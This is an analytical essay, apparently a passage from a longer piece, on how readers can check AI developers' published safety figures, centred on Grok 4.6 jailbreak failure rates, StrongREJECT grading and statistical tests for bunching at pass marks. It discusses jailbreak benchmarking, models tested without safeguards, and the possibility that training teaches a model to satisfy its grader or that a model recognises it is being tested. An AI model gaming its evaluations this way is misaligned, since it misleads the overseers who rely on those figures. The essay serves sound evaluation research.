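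The same problem now affects xAI's tests for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. xAI reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on these tests, but the June framework gives no numbers for those thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, up from 65.5% for Grok 4.5, but readers can't tell how much further the score could rise before xAI would act.

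## Checking whether a reported improvement is real

Readers can rarely repeat the test behind a published safety figure. They can still check the figure in several ways, using the developer's documents, some arithmetic and any independent results.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure definition, unit of counting, grader, pass mark and consequence | Whether two figures measure the same thing | Whether either figure is accurate |
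| Recalculate the figure under another reasonable definition | How much the result depends on the definition | Which definition is better |
| Look for bunching at the pass mark | Whether people responded to the mark | Whether the response helped anyone |
| Look at outcomes that carry no reward | Whether the improvement extends beyond the metric or came at a cost elsewhere | What caused the change |
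| Repeat the measurement on fresh cases | Whether luck or familiarity with the old test explains the result | Whether the new cases resemble real use |
| Find out who chose the definition, and when | Whether they could have picked it to suit the results | Whether they did |

### Recalculating the figure

Counting refusals as failures can greatly change a comparison. In July 2026, SpaceXAI published scores on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, that put Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%. Opus 4.8 had refused every task, while Grok 4.5 was tested without its usual safeguards. SpaceXAI later replaced the zero with Anthropic's own figure of 78.1%, which cut Grok's lead from 80 points to about two.

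Anyone who has the model's answers can also grade them again with a different grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. One method ranked first when a program only searched for refusal phrases, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). It ranked last when an AI model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, with 4 successes (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. They had no human labels for the full set, so they could measure how much the graders disagreed but not how often each one was wrong.

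### A test for bunching

The density test is a statistical check for bunching. McCrary (2007) developed it in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* for studies that compare people just above a threshold with people just below it. If nobody is aiming for the threshold, the number of results should change smoothly across it.

Suppose a health ministry has 675 weekly results from hospitals, all within five percentage points of a 95% pass mark.

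| Distance from the pass mark | Results below it | Results above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 point | 48 | 87 |
| 1 to 2 points | 54 | 81 |
| 2 to 3 points | 60 | 75 |
| 3 to 4 points | 66 | 69 |
| 4 to 5 points | 72 | 63 |

The test has four steps:

1. Draw a histogram in which no bar crosses the pass mark. (A real test uses much narrower bars than these.)
2. Fit a separate line to the bars on each side, giving more weight to those near the mark.
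3. Extend both lines to the mark. Here the line from below reaches 45 results per point and the line from above reaches 90.
4. Compare the gap with what chance could produce. The test measures the gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio, and ln(90/45) is 0.69.

McCrary's formula for the standard error, rewritten for counts, gives

√((4.8 / 5) × (1/45 + 1/90)) = 0.18

where 5 is the number of points that the fit covers on each side. The gap is 3.9 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result depends on how wide a range the fit covers, and a researcher could pick the range that gives the preferred answer. McCrary suggests trying several and reporting how far the final choice is from the one an automatic rule would make.

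Bunching at a threshold can have causes other than cheating. McCrary found a large jump at the winning line in votes within the US House of Representatives, where members can make deals beforehand and the bills most likely to reach a vote are those expected to pass narrowly. He found no jump in elections to the House, where nobody controls the exact vote. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat often reported factory pollution readings just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. A histogram alone would not show that this bunching came from false readings, while the spike in English emergency waits just under four hours came largely from faster decisions that seem to have saved lives.

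The test can also miss manipulation. If teachers move some pupils' marks up past a threshold and move an equal number down, the two effects cancel out. A new definition that moves every result far past the threshold also leaves no bunching. Finding no jump proves little when the data are sparse. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications, and over 44% of the tests could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold.

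A handful of AI models is therefore too few. With a tenth of the data in the hospital example, the same doubling would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. xAI published six dishonesty rates on the original MASK. With six results, the formula would require roughly a fortyfold jump, and it isn't reliable for samples that small. The smallest samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 observations. *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) describes a newer version of the test that doesn't use the bars, but it also needs enough results on both sides of the cut-off. If its grader gives finely graded scores, a developer could instead apply the test to thousands of single answers. Bunching just below the cut-off would suggest that training had taught the model to satisfy the grader.

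### The refusal results for Grok 4.6

In its August 2026 model card for Grok 4.6, xAI reports how often the model gave forbidden help when testers used jailbreaks.

| Set of prompts | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks, mostly over several messages | Not published | 1.0% |

The failure rate fell about eighteenfold on one set and more than doubled on another. xAI defines a failure as an answer that gives "disallowed assistance", counts failures per attack, and responds by monitoring and patching the weakness. But it does not give the number of attacks, describe the grader for these tests or set a pass mark.

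If Grok 4.6 failed at least once on the standard set, its 0.04% failure rate implies at least about 2,200 attacks, because one failure in fewer attacks would round to a higher figure. Grok 4.5 would have failed about 16 times in 2,200 attacks, compared with once for Grok 4.6, and chance would be a very poor explanation for that difference.

It is unclear whether Grok 4.5 faced the same attacks. Its 0.73% rate also appeared in July, when SpaceXAI described the test as covering both single messages and longer conversations. In August the longer conversations had their own row, and the company says it updates its attacks continuously. It may have tested Grok 4.5 again and got the same rate, or it may have copied the old figure. If it copied the figure, part of the fall could come from moving the longer conversations to their own row.

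Suppose Grok 4.6 would fail on 1.0% of the longer conversations among the July attacks and 0.04% of the rest. If half the July attacks were longer conversations, its overall failure rate on the July attacks would be 0.52%, a fall of less than a third from 0.73%. If only a tenth were longer conversations, the rate would be 0.14%, a fall of about four-fifths.

Patching could also explain some of the fall. If xAI fixed the weaknesses that testers had found in Grok 4.5 and kept the same attacks in the test, the rate would drop even if new attacks worked as well as before. If xAI instead added harder attacks, the fall understates the improvement.

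*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts. The paper's grader gives a refusal 0 and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 according to how specific and convincing it is. xAI's figures of 1.5% and 3.9% don't match a simple count of failures out of 313, although its term for them, "compliance", suggests one. The nearest counts, 5 and 12, would give 1.6% and 3.8%. xAI may have tried each prompt several times, used a different number of prompts or averaged the scores.

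These possibilities lead to different conclusions:

- With one attempt per prompt, the results would be roughly 5 failures and 12. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.
- With ten attempts per prompt, they would be about 47 failures and 122. Chance would be much less plausible, although repeated attempts at one prompt are not independent.
- If the figures are average scores, 3.9% could mean 12 fully useful answers or 49 answers that each scored 0.25. The average could also rise because Grok 4.6 is more capable and gives better answers when it doesn't refuse, even if it refuses just as often.

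Other results in the August card don't settle the matter. On a general set of harmful requests, the failure rate fell from 1.10% to 0.93%. xAI does not give the size of this set, but its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test of several thousand prompts. If the set had 5,000 prompts, failures would have fallen from 55 to about 47, which could easily be chance. The refusal rate for dangerous biology questions rose from 97.9% to 100%, but xAI does not report how many of the harmless biology questions in the same set the model refused.

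A new test by LatchBio, an outside biology software company, fills part of that gap. LatchBio mixed routine research tasks with 46 dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the test exceeded 50% on both. The 59.2% is compatible with the 100%, because disguised dangers are harder to recognise, but it shows that a perfect score on one set of tasks is weak evidence of performance on another. LatchBio adds that the latest version of Grok 4.6 it tested did significantly better than earlier versions with the same name, so its results and xAI's may not describe the same model.

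An earlier result also gives reason for caution about xAI's own set. In July, SpaceXAI cited the 0.73% as evidence that Grok 4.5 was robust. That same month, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked the model's safeguards the weakest of four leading models.

A reader may conclude that Grok 4.6 very rarely gave forbidden help in response to the August version of xAI's standard attacks, as judged by xAI's grader. The figures don't establish that it resists jailbreaks better than Grok 4.5 in general, and the StrongREJECT result is a reason to doubt that it does, though it doesn't prove the model got worse. To settle the question, xAI would need to publish the number of attempts, the StrongREJECT scoring rule, the grader's error rates, and results for both models on identical attacks in all three rows.

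Success rates over many attempts would also help, if the grader is accurate enough. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, their AI grader counted at least one success for half of the requests. The increase may reflect a real weakness, but it could also come from grader errors, which accumulate over repeated tries. If a grader wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers, and one flagged answer in 100 counts as a success, about half of all requests will seem to succeed even if every answer is harmless.

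### Paired metrics and graded consequences

Better design can prevent some of these problems, though it has drawbacks. A *paired metric* adds a second rate that gets worse if the developer improves the first in the easiest way. For example, LatchBio's test measures both how often models refuse dangerous tasks and how often they complete routine ones. Models that refused more of the dangerous tasks tended to complete fewer of the routine ones, which a refusal rate alone would not have shown.

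The second rate needs its own set of cases, and combining the two rates requires deciding how much each one matters. SpaceXAI describes LatchBio's combined score as a weighted harmonic mean, while LatchBio describes it as a weighted sum. A model that refused every task would score zero under a harmonic mean but 50% under an equally weighted sum, only 12 points below Grok 4.6's 62%. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem too.

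Graded consequences replace a single reward for passing with smaller rewards along the way. In the earlier example, the health ministry spent £3 million on £1 million payments for reaching 95%, and the hospitals improved by a total of five points. Suppose it instead paid £210,000 for each point gained up to 95%, slightly more than the £200,000 it cost a hospital to gain a point. All four failing hospitals would then improve to 95%. The ministry would spend about £5.5 million on 26 points of improvement, and the average result would be 95.6% instead of 91.4%.

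Paying hospitals for each point of improvement costs less per point than paying them for reaching a single mark, but more in total. It also pays the most to hospitals that started badly, so a hospital might let its results slip before the scheme begins. Hospitals can profit from false records at every level of performance, not only near the mark. The Chicago school results support the idea that a single mark leads people to neglect cases far from it, but they don't show that graded rewards work better. Some decisions are also hard to grade. A developer can release a model in stages, with its most dangerous abilities restricted, but it eventually has to decide whether to release those abilities at all.

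### Secret tests and outside graders

An unannounced test leaves no time to prepare. Some English hospitals drafted in extra staff while the government was measuring their waiting times, which they could do only because they knew the dates. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on them. But the model may still recognise that it is being tested, and the questions may not stay secret for long if the tester has to send them through the developer's service.

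Secret questions are also harder to correct. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, asked for essentially the same thing. They could find this because AdvBench is public, whereas only the tester could have noticed it in a secret set.

An outside grader has less reason to be lenient, but only if the party being measured doesn't control the grader's income. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their outside auditors. In a two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed the market for audits to reward accuracy. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is good evidence that honest grading can change conduct as well as the reported figures. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator and can keep a bad result private creates much the same conflict of interest. To avoid it, someone else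 has to pay the evaluator, and the developer has to give outsiders access to its models.

### Fixing definitions in advance

Before starting a clinical trial, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and emphasise the ones that look best. If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures 12 independent outcomes, there is a 46% chance at least one will appear statistically significant. Under CONSORT, a reporting guideline that 585 journals endorse, researchers should report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

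*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether trials report the outcomes they planned, by comparing all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with their protocols or registry entries. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guideline, but 58 of the trials (87%) broke it. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none.

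The 58 trials may still have reached the right conclusions, since an omitted secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. The team did not judge anyone's motives. *COMPare* reports that some editors replied that the articles accurately represented what the protocols intended. They may have been right about particular trials, but readers can't judge that unless someone tells them about the change.

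Registration without enforcement evidently did not prevent undeclared changes, but the dated record made them detectable. An AI developer could likewise publish its definition, grader and pass mark before testing a new model. The main drawback is that a poor definition may stay in use too long. Goldacre and colleagues sensibly addressed this by counting openly declared changes as correct reporting. Checking also takes work, and they spent between one and seven hours on each trial.

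Publishing raw outcomes makes such checks easier and exposes the checkers' own mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues put their coding of every outcome online, and readers' feedback revealed two errors. AI developers can't always do the same, because some harmful answers are dangerous to publish and published questions can end up in training data. They could give the full answers to vetted researchers and publish only the grade for each answer. Other readers could then recalculate the rate with a different cut-off, but they couldn't check the grading itself.

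### Contesting a secret or complex metric

Some of these remedies make a metric harder to challenge. A developer that fails a secret test can't show that the questions were unfair, and the public can't tell whether a rival deserved to pass. A formula that combines ten measures is also hard to challenge, because few people will know which measure decided the result or be able to argue about the weights. Those who can are likely to be specialists at the companies being tested.

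A tester can keep only the questions secret, and only while they are in use. It can publish the definition of failure, the grader's instructions, the pass mark and some sample questions, then release each set of questions once it is replaced. If a developer disputes a failure, a second grader can examine the answers in confidence. Complexity is easier to avoid than secrecy. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous tasks and complete at least 90% of routine ones. This rule uses two measures, but anyone can see which limit a model missed and argue for a different one.

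These measures don't fully solve the problem, because an error in a secret question may be found only after someone has used the results to make a decision. A developer that faces a fine or a ban should be able to examine the questions it failed, even if the tester then has to replace them. If the only consequence is a lower place in a public ranking, it is more reasonable to make the developer wait until the tester retires the questions.
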